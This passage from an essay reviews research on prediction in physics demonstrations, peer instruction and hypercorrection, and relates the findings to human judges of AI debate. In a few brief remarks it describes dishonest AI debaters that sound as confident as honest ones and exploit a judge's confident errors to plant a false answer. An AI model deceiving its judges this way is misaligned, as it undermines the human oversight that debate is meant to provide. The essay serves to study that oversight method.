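For outcomes, the difference between predicting and watching is 0.77 − 0.70 = 0.07, with a standard error of about 0.045, so z is about 1.6. For explanations, the difference is 0.06 and z is about 1.3. If predicting made no difference, gaps at least this large would occur about 12% and 18% of the time, respectively. The outcome results are compatible with predicting being anywhere from very slightly worse than watching to about 16 points better.

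This calculation treats the 854 answers as independent, although each student gave seven of them. Because each student met different conditions, strong and weak students partly balance out, and a better analysis might find a clearer effect. But whole sections saw the demonstration together, so one good instructor or lively discussion could improve many answers at once, which makes the evidence weaker than 854 independent answers would be. Working out which of these matters more would require the individual answers.

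Students who predicted the outcome gave significantly better explanations than students who saw no demonstration (p = 0.04), while students who only watched did not (p = 0.64). These results are the basis for the usual summary that predicting helps and watching does not, but they don't establish a significant difference between predicting and watching. Crouch and colleagues also say that predicting nearly quadrupled the improvement in explanations, from 2 percentage points to 8. Because that ratio starts from only 2 points, a few more correct answers could change it a lot.

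The evidence for the discuss condition as a whole is stronger. The same test, comparing this condition with watching, gives a z of about 2.7 for outcomes and 1.7 for explanations. But the condition includes a prediction, so we can't tell how much of its advantage came from writing and talking. It took eight more minutes than the predict condition but did only slightly better, which surprised Crouch and colleagues.

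Predicting probably helped a little. Students did better on both measures with each added activity, and predicting took only two minutes. It would take little time in a debate too. The experiment is often cited for a stronger claim, though. In their 2017 workshop, Sokoloff and Thornton said that research by Mazur's group had shown that most students who make no prediction cannot describe the outcome correctly. But in the 2004 experiment, 70% of students who only watched the demonstration gave the correct outcome at the end of the semester, as did 61% of those who had never seen it.

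### What the students could explain

The test reused the situations from class, so students could get the outcome right by remembering it. A full explanation was harder to get right that way. About 70% of explanations were still wrong or incomplete after students made predictions, as were 68% after discussion.

One of the seven demonstrations shows that students can get the outcome right without understanding why it happens. A light plank rests on two scales, one under each end, with a metal block in the middle, and both scales show the same reading. When the instructor moves the block directly over the right-hand scale, that scale's reading doubles and the other's drops to zero. In a 2006 conference talk, also called *Classroom demonstrations*, Crouch reported that 24% of students gave a correct answer that mentioned torque, the turning effect of the block's weight. Another 38% used proportional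 reasoning, which can produce the right readings without any understanding of why they are right. A further 20% thought that the readings did not depend on where the block was. One student answered, "As demonstrated in lecture, both scales will read 10N".

The rest of the course probably taught the students more than the demonstrations did. In the predict condition, only 26% of students' in-class predictions were correct. By the end of the semester, 61% of students' answers about demonstrations they had not seen were correct. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the class question offered tempting wrong options and the final test did not. But the 35-point difference between them is much larger than the 7-point difference between predicting and watching.

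Roughly three-quarters of the predictions were wrong, so a student who predicted usually had a wrong idea to correct. Correct explanations were uncommon at the end of the semester.

### Demonstrations that target a misconception

Sokoloff and Thornton design each demonstration around a particular wrong idea, whereas lecturers usually choose a classic demonstration because it illustrates the physics well. In one of theirs, a lens forms an image of a light bulb on a screen, and the lecturer covers half of the lens with a card. Many students expect half of the image to disappear. The whole image stays but gets dimmer, because light from every point on the bulb passes through every part of the lens. When Sokoloff and Thornton asked students to continue four rays of light through a lens to the screen, 33% did so correctly after traditional teaching and 76% after one lecture of ILDs.

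Crouch and colleagues thought their standard demonstrations might have limited what students could learn, so they ran a follow-up in which a third of the demonstrations were ILDs. Crouch presented results for three of these ILDs in a 2006 talk.

| Condition | Answers on outcomes | Correct outcome | Correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | 162 | 46% | 36% |
| Observe | 41 | 61% | 42% |
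| Predict | 31 | 74% | 58% |
| Predict, then reflect and discuss | 30 | 87% | 67% |

Students who predicted did better than those who only watched by 13 points on outcomes and 16 on explanations, a larger advantage than before. But with 31 and 41 answers, the same test gives a z of about 1.2 and 1.3. Students who also discussed the result did better than those who only watched by 26 points on outcomes and 25 on explanations, with z above 2 for both. This fits Crouch and colleagues' explanation that discussion helps more when the demonstration exposes a specific wrong idea for students to discuss. The discussion condition was also the closest the Harvard group came to the full eight steps, and it produced the highest share of correct explanations in either experiment.

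To design a demonstration this way, someone has to find out which wrong idea people hold and then find an experiment that contradicts it. Sokoloff and Thornton had years of research on students to draw on.

### How far individual students changed

Zimrot and Ashkenazi (2007), in *Interactive lecture demonstrations*, interviewed students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem because test scores don't show what happens to a student whose prediction fails. Ashkenazi taught chemistry there to about 200 first-year biology students a year and used a version of the ILD procedure in one lecture a week.

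In one demonstration, a glass bulb with no air in it sits above an open glass of green water, with a closed valve between them. When the instructor opens the valve, the water shoots up into the bulb because the air in the room pushes down on the water in the glass, though it looks as if the vacuum sucked it up. The instructor then repeats the experiment with the water sealed in a rigid bulb, where the air cannot push on it, and the water stays at the bottom. Each year, only about a third of students predicted that it would.

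Zimrot and Ashkenazi picked twelve students who had filled in every prediction sheet and done all the homework, and interviewed each of them three times for about an hour. They found three levels of change:

- At the high level, students remembered what had happened and explained it with the scientific model.
- At the medium level, they remembered it and knew that their old idea did not fit, but they had not adopted the scientific one. One student had learned in class that a vacuum is not a force, and then insisted during the interview that it pulls.
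- At the low level, they could not remember the result and usually gave their original prediction again. When the interviewer told one of them that the water had stayed down, she suggested that liquids might behave differently from gases.

When asked, a student at the high level said they had changed their mind during the course, after the instructor's explanation and some reading, and not when they saw the water stay down. The result surprised the student, who remembered it because of the surprise and thought about it afterwards. A debate that lasts a few minutes doesn't allow most of that time.

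Some students at the high level still used their old idea when the interviewer changed the apparatus, for example by replacing the rigid bulb with a soft plastic bag that the air could squeeze. They answered correctly after the interviewer told them to look back at their prediction sheets for a similar case. The sheet was still useful weeks after the lecture as a record of the failed prediction.

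To measure what the interactive steps added, Ashkenazi stopped using them halfway through the autumn 2002 course. He still performed the demonstrations and told students which mistakes were common, and he used the time saved to explain the science in more detail. The 2003 class followed the full procedure throughout. Both classes took an unannounced test on the last day. For each topic, it had one question about the outcome of a demonstration and one about the explanation.

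On the topics from the second half of the course, 52.8% of answers in the full version were at the high level, with both questions correct, compared with 38.3% without the interactive steps. Answers at the low level, where the student got the outcome wrong, made up 34.4% in the full version and 51.8% without the steps. After adjusting for the classes' scores on the first half, Zimrot and Ashkenazi report an effect of 0.48 standard deviations, which they call medium.

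The 2003 class was ahead by 6.7 points on the topics from the first half, when Ashkenazi taught both classes the same way. The gap grew to 14.5 points in the second half, so the interactive steps may account for about 8 of those points, or about 11 by the researchers' adjustment. Either figure suggests a moderate benefit. This is the combined effect of the predictions, discussions and votes, and Zimrot and Ashkenazi acknowledge that it may have come from social interaction rather than from the conflict between prediction and result.

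Even with the full procedure, a third of answers were wrong about the outcome of an experiment that the class had predicted, argued over and watched on a large screen. This is the more worrying finding for anyone who wants to change minds by showing results. Zimrot and Ashkenazi suggest that students who can't make sense of a result quickly forget it, so the method fails the students who need it most.

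### Whose prediction it is

Students in ordinary physics laboratories also predict results, observe them and explain any difference, but recent studies have found that laboratories designed to confirm lectures don't measurably improve students' knowledge of physics. In *Seeing the real world*, Emily Smith and N.G. Holmes ask why predicting would help in a demonstration but not in these laboratories. They base their answer on earlier research and did not run an experiment to test it.

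They first point to the source of the prediction. Before a demonstration, students predict from whatever they have, including intuition and everyday experience, so a surprising result contradicts one of their own ideas. In a laboratory of this kind, students put numbers into an equation from the lecture. A student who believes that a cart has no acceleration when it turns around can calculate the correct value from the formula, measure it, and never notice that the belief was wrong.

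Students in a laboratory also have to deal with equipment, noisy data, a notebook and their partners. In a demonstration, the lecturer handles most of this, and the students only have to compare the prediction with the result. Smith and Holmes argue that a demonstration of 15 to 20 minutes might therefore teach the content more efficiently than a laboratory session of two or three hours.

Thornton and Sokoloff's own laboratories suggest that who makes the prediction matters more than the setting. Groups of two to four students predicted the results themselves, measured them with the same kind of sensors as in the ILDs, and compared the two. After four of these laboratories and a lecture of ILDs on motion, about 70% of a group of 72 Oregon students gave Newtonian answers, even though they had plenty of equipment to handle in the laboratories.

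Chinn and Malhotra's results with children suggest the opposite, because the children who did best had heard the scientists' explanation beforehand and so predicted from authority. But they predicted the exact result they were about to see, and the explanation told them why it would happen. A laboratory student who calculates a number from an equation may not have predicted the exact result they will see or know why it would happen.

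This affects who should write the prediction in a debate. If the honest debater tells the judge what the opponent's view implies and then shows that it does not happen, the failed prediction is the opponent's, and the judge could accept the result without noticing that their own belief had also failed. Asking the judge to work out the prediction takes longer and gives the debater less control over what the judge will say, but it also shows the debater which idea the judge holds.

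## Peer instruction and the first vote

Peer instruction is the classroom method closest to a debate. Students record an answer and then hear a neighbour argue for a different one, with no measurement to show who is right. In an interactive lecture demonstration, by contrast, students record a prediction and a sensor then shows whether it was correct. Peer instruction is therefore a good place to see how people who have committed to an answer respond to argument alone.

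### One round

In peer instruction, a lecturer gives a series of short talks, each about one idea, and follows each talk with a multiple-choice question. For example, students might have to choose the acceleration of a ball thrown straight up when it is at its highest point. Many will wrongly choose zero, as they do for the fan cart at its turning point.

PhysPort, a website about methods of teaching physics, gives an outline in which one round takes about 15 minutes:

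1. The lecturer talks for seven to ten minutes, then shows the question.
2. Students think silently for a minute or two.
3. Each student votes, often with a handheld device called a clicker.
4. Students discuss their answers in small groups for two to four minutes.
5. Each student votes again.
6. The lecturer explains the correct answer.

The lecturer uses the first vote to decide whether a discussion is worthwhile. Crouch and Mazur recommend discussion when between 35% and 70% of first votes are correct, and they found the largest improvement when about half were correct. Above 70%, there is little left to gain. Below 35%, the question may be ambiguous, or too few students may understand the idea to explain it to the others.

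An invented example shows how the number of students who know the answer could fall faster than the number who vote for it. Suppose 200 students answer a question with five options, and everyone who doesn't know the answer guesses at random. If 100 of them are right, about 75 know the answer and 25 guessed. If only 60 are right, about 25 know it and 35 guessed, so most of the students with the correct answer have no good reason to give their neighbours. Real students are often drawn to a particular wrong option, which would mean fewer lucky guesses.

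A discussion between students is easier to trust than an AI debate. Both students argue for what they believe, know roughly as much as each other and are free to change their minds, and the lecturer tells everyone the answer at the end. In an AI debate, one side may be arguing for a false answer on purpose, both sides know more than the judge, and nobody announces who was right.

### Ten years of results at Harvard

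Crouch and Mazur measured progress with the Force Concept Inventory. The table gives average scores for some of the years they report. Students did not take the test at the start of the course in 1990 and 1999, so Crouch and Mazur estimated those scores from other years.

| Year | Course | Teaching | Before | After | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Calculus-based | Lectures | about 70% | 78% | 0.25 |
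| 1991 | Calculus-based | Peer instruction | 71% | 85% | 0.49 |
| 1997 | Calculus-based | Peer instruction | 67% | 92% | 0.74 |
| 1998 | Algebra-based | Peer instruction | 50% | 83% | 0.65 |
| 1999 | Algebra-based | Lectures | about 48% | 69% | 0.40 |
| 2000 | Algebra-based | Peer instruction | 47% | 80% | 0.63 |

The normalized gain in the calculus-based course doubled in the first year of peer instruction. The figures for 1990 and 1991 are very close to Hake's averages for lecture courses and interactive courses, respectively. The later rise to 0.74 cannot be attributed to peer instruction alone, because the course also adopted a new mechanics text in 1995 and group work in the weekly discussion sections from 1996, among other changes. The rise did not depend on Mazur, since three other lecturers taught the course in 1997.

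The algebra-based course went back to lectures for a year, and its gain dropped from 0.65 to 0.40 before recovering. A different instructor gave those lectures, which may explain part of the drop.

Students' ability to calculate did not decline, although lectures now spent less time on it. In 1991, Crouch and Mazur reused the 1985 final exam, which was entirely quantitative. The average score was 69%, up from 63% in 1985.

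Crouch and Mazur also tested whether students in the algebra-based course had understood the ideas or only remembered the answers. At the end of the semester, students had to explain their answers to questions that applied the same ideas in a new physical setting. About as many succeeded as had voted correctly after discussion in class, and significantly more than had voted correctly before it. They acknowledge that the rest of the course also helped.

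Peer instruction has had mostly good results elsewhere. The literature review *Research-Based Implementation of Peer Instruction* includes a survey by Mazur's group that covered 30 courses at 11 institutions. The normalized gain was between 0.30 and 0.70 in 27 of the courses and lower in the other three. The group had emailed more than 2,700 instructors and obtained usable scores from 108, so successful courses were probably overrepresented. At a two-year college whose students had a weaker background in physics, the gain was 0.49, almost the same as at Harvard. In a computer science course, final exam scores were only 4.4% higher than in a lecture course, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

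### What the first vote adds

These comparisons change several parts of a course at once, including the voting, the discussion and the reading before class. In *When Talking Is Better Than Staying Quiet*, Lasry, Charles and colleagues tested the discussion separately. They gave nine conceptual questions to three introductory physics classes in Quebec, with 24, 30 and 32 students aged 17 to 19, in the first week of the school year. Six questions were about a ball thrown upwards and three were about a mug sliding off a table. Every student voted twice on each question, and nobody saw the results of any vote until the end.

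One class discussed each question for about a minute between the votes. The other two spent the minute either reflecting silently or looking at science cartoons, which were meant to stop them thinking about the question. One of these classes reflected on the first five questions and saw cartoons on the last four, and the other did the reverse. The share of correct answers rose in all three conditions:

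- **Cartoons:** 3.4 percentage points.
- **Silent reflection:** 9.7 points.
- **Discussion:** 21.0 points.

Discussion therefore helped students more than extra time to think did. Lasry and colleagues suggest that the small improvement after the cartoons came from answering the same question twice, since taking a test can help people learn.

The comparison between discussion and reflection is weaker than the one between reflection and cartoons, because only one class discussed the questions. Lasry and colleagues could not rotate that class through the other conditions, since it is hard to stop students talking once they have started. The three classes did have similar scores on the Force Concept Inventory beforehand, though. Another weakness is that the second vote came only a minute or so after the first, so some students in the discussion class may have copied a neighbour.

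Every student in this experiment voted first, so the experiment shows what discussion adds after a commitment but not what the commitment itself adds. Lasry, Charles and Whittaker addressed this in *Effective variations of peer instruction* (2016), which reports the same experiment and a second one. The second experiment compared a lecture class with three versions of peer instruction, which differed in whether students had to commit to an answer before the discussion and whether they had to reach a consensus after it. There were 108 students in all.

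All three versions produced more conceptual learning and better problem solving than the lectures. The only difference the researchers found between the versions was that students who did not have to reach a consensus moved away from experts' views and beliefs over the course. Requiring a commitment made no difference that the researchers could detect. They recommend that lecturers always include a discussion and consider asking for a consensus, but make no recommendation about the first vote.

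This does not rule out a benefit from commitment, because the study was probably too small to detect one as small as predicting seemed to give in the Harvard demonstrations. If the four groups were the same size, each had 27 students, and a comparison between two groups that small can reliably detect only a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. *Technology Supported Collaboration and Learning* (Charles, Lasry and colleagues, 2009) seems to be an earlier account of the same comparison. It describes the design as quasi-experimental, meaning that the researchers did not assign students to the groups at random.

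There is better evidence that the first vote changes the discussion. Many professors skip it and go straight from the question to the discussion, and the review describes two studies of what happens when they do:

- Nicol and Boyle (2003) asked engineering students who had tried both ways. Of these, 82% preferred to answer individually first. They said that when they started with the discussion, they often accepted answers from more confident students without thinking critically.
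- Nielsen and colleagues (2014) alternated the two ways in four sections of a physics course with 279 students. When students had voted first, they talked for longer, and the median time they spent presenting ideas and explanations was 90% higher.

Neither study measured whether students learned more. The reviewers still advise lecturers to keep the first vote, but call for more research to confirm its importance. The most useful of these results for debate is what the engineering students said about confident classmates. A judge who has already worked out an answer may be harder for a confident debater to sway, whether that debater is honest or dishonest.

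### Confidence or reasons

Second votes are usually more accurate than first votes because students give up wrong answers more readily than right ones. Tullis and Goldstone (2020), in *Why does peer instruction benefit student learning?*, calculated that 59% of wrong first answers in Mazur's course became right after discussion, while 13% of right answers became wrong. They also collected 1,657 responses from 208 students in six psychology and educational psychology classes, who rated their confidence from 1 to 10 with each vote. In these classes, discussion raised accuracy from 65% to 72%. Students corrected 28% of their wrong answers and abandoned 5% of their right ones.

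Students' answers could improve after discussion without the students understanding anything new. Confident students were more often right, so a class would improve if each pair adopted the answer of its more confident member. Confidence did affect students' choices when partners disagreed. Each extra point of a student's own confidence multiplied the odds of keeping their answer by 1.25, and each point less of their partner's confidence multiplied those odds by 1.19.

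But students didn't rely only on confidence. When partners disagreed, their final answers matched the more confident partner's only 58% of the time. If they had always chosen that partner's answer, their accuracy would have been 69% instead of 72%, a small but statistically significant difference.

The stronger evidence for reasoning is that students with the same level of confidence were much more likely to keep a correct answer than a wrong one. Being correct multiplied the odds of keeping a first answer by 4.48, about as much as nearly seven extra points of confidence. In Tullis and Goldstone's model, when two students of average confidence disagree, a student keeps a wrong answer about 46% of the time and a correct one about 79% of the time. Tullis and Goldstone conclude that discussion lets students test whether an answer makes sense better than they could alone.

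Some of this effect may have come from other cues. Classmates may know who usually gets the answers right, and a rating on a form may not capture how sure someone sounds. Most students in the study did not have to tell their partner their rating. Grading also affects who does the talking. The review describes a comparison of two astronomy classes, one that gave full credit for any answer and one that gave a wrong vote only a third of the credit for a right one. One partner dominated the conversations more in the second class.

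A judge in a debate between AI systems cannot rely on confidence, because a dishonest debater can sound as sure as an honest one. Tullis and Goldstone's results are still somewhat encouraging for debate, because they suggest that students did more than follow their most confident classmates. But those students were hearing sincere mistakes, which may be easier to spot than the flaws in an argument made to win.

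Pairs who were both wrong at first are a harder test, since neither partner has the right answer to pass on. Students who began with a wrong answer had a partner with the same answer 43% of the time. The published percentages imply that only about one in ten of the students in these matching pairs changed to the correct answer, compared with 42% of those whose partner disagreed. Confidence still rose by about a point on average when partners agreed on a wrong answer, slightly less than when they agreed on a correct one.

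The 42% includes students whose partner was right and students whose partner had a different wrong answer, so it does not show how often two wrong students worked out the answer together. An earlier experiment, described in the review, suggests that this sometimes happens. Smith and colleagues (2009) gave about 350 genetics students 16 pairs of questions. The two questions in each pair tested the same concept with different stories. Students voted on the first question, discussed it and voted again, then answered the second question. Of those who had corrected their answer during the discussion, 77% also got the second question right, so most had not just copied. A statistical analysis suggested that some of the students who improved were in groups where nobody knew the answer at first.

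James and Willoughby (2011) recorded 361 student conversations in astronomy classes, with less encouraging results. In 26% of the conversations, a student's vote suggested an understanding that the conversation did not support. In 62%, students brought up ideas that were wrong or that the researchers had not anticipated. A correct second vote is therefore weak evidence that a student has revised the belief behind the first one.

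### When most of the class starts out wrong

If most people in a room share a misconception, most of the arguments they hear will support it. Tullis and Goldstone cite Koriat (2015), who found that when the most common answer in a group is wrong, discussion makes people more likely to choose it and more confident in it. Tullis and Goldstone think this applies mainly to simple questions of fact or perception. On questions that people can reason about, one person with a good argument can persuade the others.

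Their own results fit this, because accuracy improved even on questions that fewer than half of the students had answered correctly at first. The review also cites studies in which students benefited from discussion when fewer than 35% of first votes were correct, below the minimum that Crouch and Mazur recommend. Neither result means that most students usually ended up with the right answer, since a class can improve from 25% to only 40% correct.

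Showing students how the class voted can push them towards the most common answer. Perez and colleagues (2010) showed 629 biology students a bar chart of the first vote before half of their discussions. Students who had seen the chart were 30% more likely to change to the most common answer, and the effect was stronger on difficult questions. In interviews for another study, students said they took the most common answer to be the most correct, and they were less willing to defend a different one. However, Brooks and Koretsky (2011) found that chemistry students moved towards the most common answer about as much whether or not they had seen the chart. Those who had seen it were more confident when they agreed with the majority, even if the majority was wrong.

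The American Society for Cell Biology warns in its teaching guide that students who feel unsure of themselves may be particularly likely to answer wrongly after a discussion. The obvious precaution is to keep the first votes private until everyone has voted again.

The same problem would affect majority voting among several judges, one of the remedies that Irving and colleagues suggested for judges with false beliefs. If five judges each have a 60% chance of being wrong and decide independently, the majority will be wrong 68% of the time. Adding judges helps only if each is more likely to be right than wrong.

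A lecturer who sees too few correct votes can explain the idea again or give a hint before the students talk. A judge in a debate can get a hint only from one of the debaters, who have less authority than a lecturer.

Seeing a result that contradicts the majority can also help the few students who are right. In the Harvard demonstrations, only 26% of students' predictions were correct, too few for a useful discussion under Crouch and Mazur's rule. But students in the discuss condition talked after watching the demonstration, so those with the right idea could point to what everyone had just seen. The experiment had no group that talked before watching, so we can't tell how much the order mattered.

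## Laboratory experiments on being wrong before being told

In a classroom, prediction usually comes with discussion, extra time and a lecturer's explanation. Laboratory researchers can hold these constant and vary only whether people state their expectation before or after they see the answer. Several such experiments suggest that people learn an answer better if they have first committed to a wrong one. But in experiments on simple perceptual decisions, people who have just made a choice give too little weight to evidence against it.

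### Predicting an answer or judging it afterwards

Brod, Hasselhorn and Bunge (2018), in *When generating a prediction boosts learning*, asked 36 students in Frankfurt which of two European countries had the larger population. In one condition, students saw two flags, had about four seconds to answer on a five-point scale, and then saw both populations. In the other, they saw the populations first and used the same scale to say what they would have expected, which the researchers call a postdiction. Every student did both conditions, with a different set of twelve countries in each.

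Both conditions took the same total time and made students think about what they already knew. Students who judged afterwards saw the correct figures for 7.75 seconds instead of 3.5, which gave them an advantage. If predicting still worked better, it would have to be because students predicted before they saw the answer.

Students ranked the twelve countries by population before and after seeing 40 pairs. On average, the number of places between a country's ranking and its correct position fell from 2.33 to 0.90 with predictions, and from 2.12 to 1.11 with postdictions. The improvement was 0.42 places larger with predictions, or about half a standard deviation. But half of that difference is accounted for by students happening to start further from the correct order in the prediction condition.

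The researchers also measured surprise by tracking students' pupils, which widen briefly in response to unexpected events. Pupils also react to light, so the researchers matched the brightness of the screens. Answers that contradicted a student's expectation widened the pupils more than answers that agreed with it, but only when the student had predicted first. Students with a larger surprise response also improved more (a correlation of 0.34), though only in the prediction condition.

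These results are weaker than they look, because the researchers used one-sided tests, which count only effects in the expected direction. With the more common two-sided test, neither the correlation nor the difference in surprise between the two conditions would quite reach significance.

In a second task, the same students learned the results of German football matches. Predicting made no difference to how many results they remembered overall, but it helped them remember the results that contradicted their expectations, which were only 8 or 9 of the 30 matches in each condition.

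*Explicitly predicting outcomes enhances learning of expectancy-violating information* (Brod, Greve and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar pattern with facts such as how many out of 10 animal species are insects. The study tested 23 pupils aged 10 to 14. When pupils saw the number first and then said what they had expected, they remembered it less well the further it was from that expectation. When they predicted first, they remembered best the numbers that were very close to their prediction or very far from it. Neither condition led to better memory overall. Predicting therefore seems most useful to people who are badly wrong, as people with a misconception often are.

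A Covid lockdown cut this experiment short, and participants' surprise did not predict what they remembered. In a second experiment, 28 university students made only predictions, on twice as many facts. Students were more likely to remember an answer if their pupils had widened more than usual for them when they saw it, but only when the answer was far from their prediction. When the researchers reanalysed 1,000 random halves of this data, the link was significant in only 260, so the first experiment could easily have missed it.

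In the first experiment, pupils' predictions were on average 2.36 away from the correct number, but the expectations they reported after learning the answer were only 1.63 away. Psychologists call this tendency to overestimate how close one would have come to a known answer hindsight bias. The researchers also cite a 2021 experiment by Bein, Plotkin and Davachi, in which people remembered unexpected outcomes better only if they also remembered what they had predicted.

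Predicting is not clearly better than other ways of making people think. *Lighting the wick in the candle of learning* (Brod and Breitwieser, 2019) found that people were more curious about a number after predicting it than after thinking of an example of the fact, but remembered no more numbers overall. *Cognitive Prerequisites for Generative Learning* (Breitwieser and Brod, 2021) found that children aged 9 to 11 remembered more after predicting than after giving examples, whereas university students did equally well with both.

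### Surprised children who did not learn

Surprise alone may not be enough to improve learning. Brod, Breitwieser and colleagues (2020), in *Being proven wrong elicits learning in children*, gave the country and football tasks to 51 children, nearly all aged 9 to 11. The children's pupils widened when a prediction failed, as the students' had. But predicting gave them no advantage, since their ordering of the countries improved by 0.98 places when they predicted and 1.03 when they judged afterwards. The children who were more surprised did not learn more.

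The children recalled 32% of the football results when they predicted them first and 33% when they judged them afterwards. They recalled 27% after deciding which of two club logos was bigger, a task that required no knowledge of football. Thinking about the teams helped, but it did not matter whether they did so before or after seeing the result. After predicting, they recalled 38% of the results they had expected and 21% of those they had not. The 21% is about what they would get by guessing among the five options.

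The researchers suspected that some children could not set their old expectation aside. They measured this ability with a game in which children press a button on the same side as a heart but on the opposite side from a flower. For the flower, they must suppress the obvious response, which psychologists call inhibition. Inhibition is one of the executive functions, the mental abilities people use to control attention and behaviour. When children predicted first, those with better inhibition lost less accuracy on unexpected results (a correlation of 0.40). The correlation was weaker and not significant when they judged afterwards. Another factor, such as motivation, could explain both skills.

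Younger children did benefit from predicting in a task about a real misconception. Theobald and Brod (2021), in *Tackling Scientific Misconceptions*, tested 94 children aged six to nine at a natural history museum. Many children believe that a heavier object pushes aside more water when held under the surface, but only the object's size matters. The children saw pairs of balls made of polystyrene, wood or lead. Half predicted which ball would push aside more water before seeing the result, and half said afterwards what they would have expected. The researchers analysed 80 children, excluding those who already knew the rule and six with implausibly low scores.

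| Correct answers | Predicted first | Judged afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task, where weight gave the wrong answer | 33% | 36% |
| After the task, where weight gave the wrong answer | 97% | 87% |
| New kinds of problem | 86% | 74% |

The new problems used cubes instead of balls, or asked children to mark how high the water would rise. The advantage on these problems was 0.56 standard deviations. Children whose pupils widened more after a wrong prediction were also more likely to get the next misleading pair right. The experiment was a single session of about half an hour, with no later test. Theobald and Brod expect the benefit to fade without practice.

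Most children in both groups learned the rule, so predicting sped up learning rather than making it possible. Predicting could also have done nothing, while judging afterwards harmed learning by making children restate a wrong belief just after they had seen the right answer. Theobald and Brod found no sign of this, since the children who gave more wrong answers afterwards improved as much as the others.

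Predicting helped children of six to nine but not children of nine to eleven, which is odd if the difficulty is an immature ability to suppress old ideas. The difference between the tasks probably explains it. The younger children saw pairs of balls that all supported the same simple rule, so a child who was surprised by one result could use it to get the next one right. The older children learned the results of football matches, where an unexpected win by one team does not help with predicting the next match.

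A follow-up with 97 children shows how much the choice of evidence matters. In *Do reflection prompts promote children's conflict monitoring and revision of misconceptions?*, Theobald, Colantonio and colleagues (2024) asked all the children to predict and, before each block, told half of them to think about how their answers related to what they had learned so far. These children learned the rule faster, but both groups did equally well at the end. Both groups improved sharply at around the 18th pair, when the researchers introduced balls of the same size but different weights. Until then, a child could still explain the results partly by weight, which is hard to do once a heavy ball and a light ball of the same size displace the same amount of water.

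After each result, the researchers also asked the children whether they had expected it. Children who had just predicted wrongly said yes about half the time. Some may not have understood the question, and others may have wanted to be right. A teacher who relied on their answers would have missed about half of the wrong predictions.

### Errors made with high confidence

Butterfield and Metcalfe (2001) found that people are more likely to correct errors they made with high confidence than errors they made with low confidence. Researchers now call this the hypercorrection effect. Butterfield and Metcalfe had expected the opposite, because a wrong answer that comes strongly to mind should get in the way of the right one.

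In the procedure Brod describes, students answered trivia questions, rated their confidence in each answer and then saw the correct one. Five minutes later, they took the test again. They remembered the correct answer better when they had been confident in their wrong answer than when they had been hesitant. If both the old error and the correct answer came to mind in the second test, they nearly always knew which was right.

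Researchers usually measure the effect with a statistic called gamma. Take all the pairs of a person's errors in which the person later corrected one but not the other, and was more confident in one than the other. Then:

gamma = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs in which the person corrected the more confident error, and D is the number in which the person corrected the less confident one. Gamma is 0 if confidence makes no difference. In *Memory and truth* (2019), the average gamma for 24 participants was 0.26, so the more confident error was corrected in about 63 of every 100 such pairs and the less confident one in about 37.

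That experiment also tested false feedback. After participants gave a wrong answer, the researchers showed them a different wrong answer to learn. Participants were more likely to learn it if they had been confident in their own error (gamma was about 0.41). The experiment measured whether they could produce the answer they had seen, not whether they believed it. It still suggests that being confidently wrong makes people receptive to whatever correction comes next. A dishonest debater could also exploit this by getting the judge to make a mistake and then supplying a different false answer.

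Most hypercorrection experiments have used trivia questions in a laboratory, as *Hypercorrection of high-confidence errors in the classroom* (2018) points out. They also usually retest people within minutes. Butler, Fazio and Marsh (2011), in *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return*, asked people general-knowledge science questions, told them the correct answers, and retested half immediately and half a week later. The effect was still there after a week. But when people had forgotten the correct answer, they were more likely to go back to an error they had made confidently than to one they had made hesitantly.

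Both findings can be true of the same people. Suppose someone makes 100 confident errors and 100 hesitant ones. A week later, they might still correct 60 of the confident errors and 45 of the hesitant ones. They might repeat 25 of the 40 remaining confident errors but only 15 of the 55 remaining hesitant ones, and give a different wrong answer or no answer to the other questions. The confident errors would then be both corrected more often and repeated more often than the hesitant ones.

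Old errors that return later are a problem for a teacher, who wants students to remember the right answer next month. They would matter to a debate judge mainly if the judge had to decide related questions later, because a judge usually gives a verdict within minutes of seeing the evidence, as in the 2001 experiment.

### Surprise or partial knowledge

There are two main explanations for hypercorrection. One is that people are surprised to find that an answer they were sure of is wrong, so they pay more attention to the correct one. The other is that people tend to be confident about subjects they know well. Someone who confidently says that Sydney is the capital of Australia has probably heard of Canberra and only has to connect it with the question. Someone who guesses the capital of an unfamiliar country may be learning a new name. In this second explanation, confidence is a sign of knowledge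 and does not itself help people learn.

To separate the effects of confidence and prior knowledge, researchers have to measure both and see which better predicts correction. Sitzman, Rhodes and Tauber (2013) did this in *Prior knowledge is more predictive of error correction than subjective confidence*, and the title gives the result. This is evidence against surprise as the complete explanation, but it doesn't show that surprise has no effect.

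Direct evidence also supports surprise as an explanation. Brod's review describes work by Butterfield and Mangels, who recorded electrical activity in the brain while people read the correct answers. Signs of surprise and arousal in the recordings were associated with better memory later, especially after confident errors. Fazio's dissertation, *Understanding the Hypercorrection Effect* (2010), reports that people remembered incidental details of the feedback better when it clashed with their expectations. Knowing more about a topic would not help people remember what the feedback looked like, so this result is hard to explain by knowledge alone.

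In the 2022 experiment with university students, participants also rated their confidence and had known almost none of the facts beforehand, but the results do not clearly support hypercorrection. Brod, Greve and colleagues concluded that the advantage for both very accurate and very inaccurate predictions was greater when people were confident. In their statistical model, however, the benefit of confidence shrank as predictions got further from the truth. That fits the idea that people remember a number well when they were confident and nearly right.

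Which account is right matters for debate, where the judge usually knows less than the debaters. If surprise is the main cause, an honest debater could benefit from showing a confident judge to be wrong on almost any topic. If partial knowledge is the main cause, the correction will work best when the judge already knows most of the relevant facts, as with the ice cube puzzle, where most people know that ice floats and that it turns back into the same amount of water.

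### Evidence that arrives after a choice

Apart from the false feedback in the 2019 experiment, everyone in the experiments so far eventually saw the correct answer, and nobody disputed it. But people often have to decide without being told who is right, by combining pieces of evidence that are each unreliable. Making a choice in these conditions can distort how they use later evidence.

Talluri and colleagues showed this in 2018 with one task about the direction of moving dots and another about numbers. *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence* (2021) explains how they measured the effect. In the number task, participants had to estimate an average from two sets of numbers. After the first set, they had to choose whether the average was above or below 50. They then saw the second set and gave their estimate. Leaving out random error, the researchers' model is:

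estimate = w₁ × (first set) + w₂ × (second set)

The weights w₁ and w₂ measure how much each set influenced the estimate. The researchers calculated w₂ separately for trials in which the second set agreed with the participant's choice and trials in which it contradicted that choice. In both the number task and the dots task, w₂ was larger when the second set agreed. The two values would have been the same if people had used all the evidence fairly.

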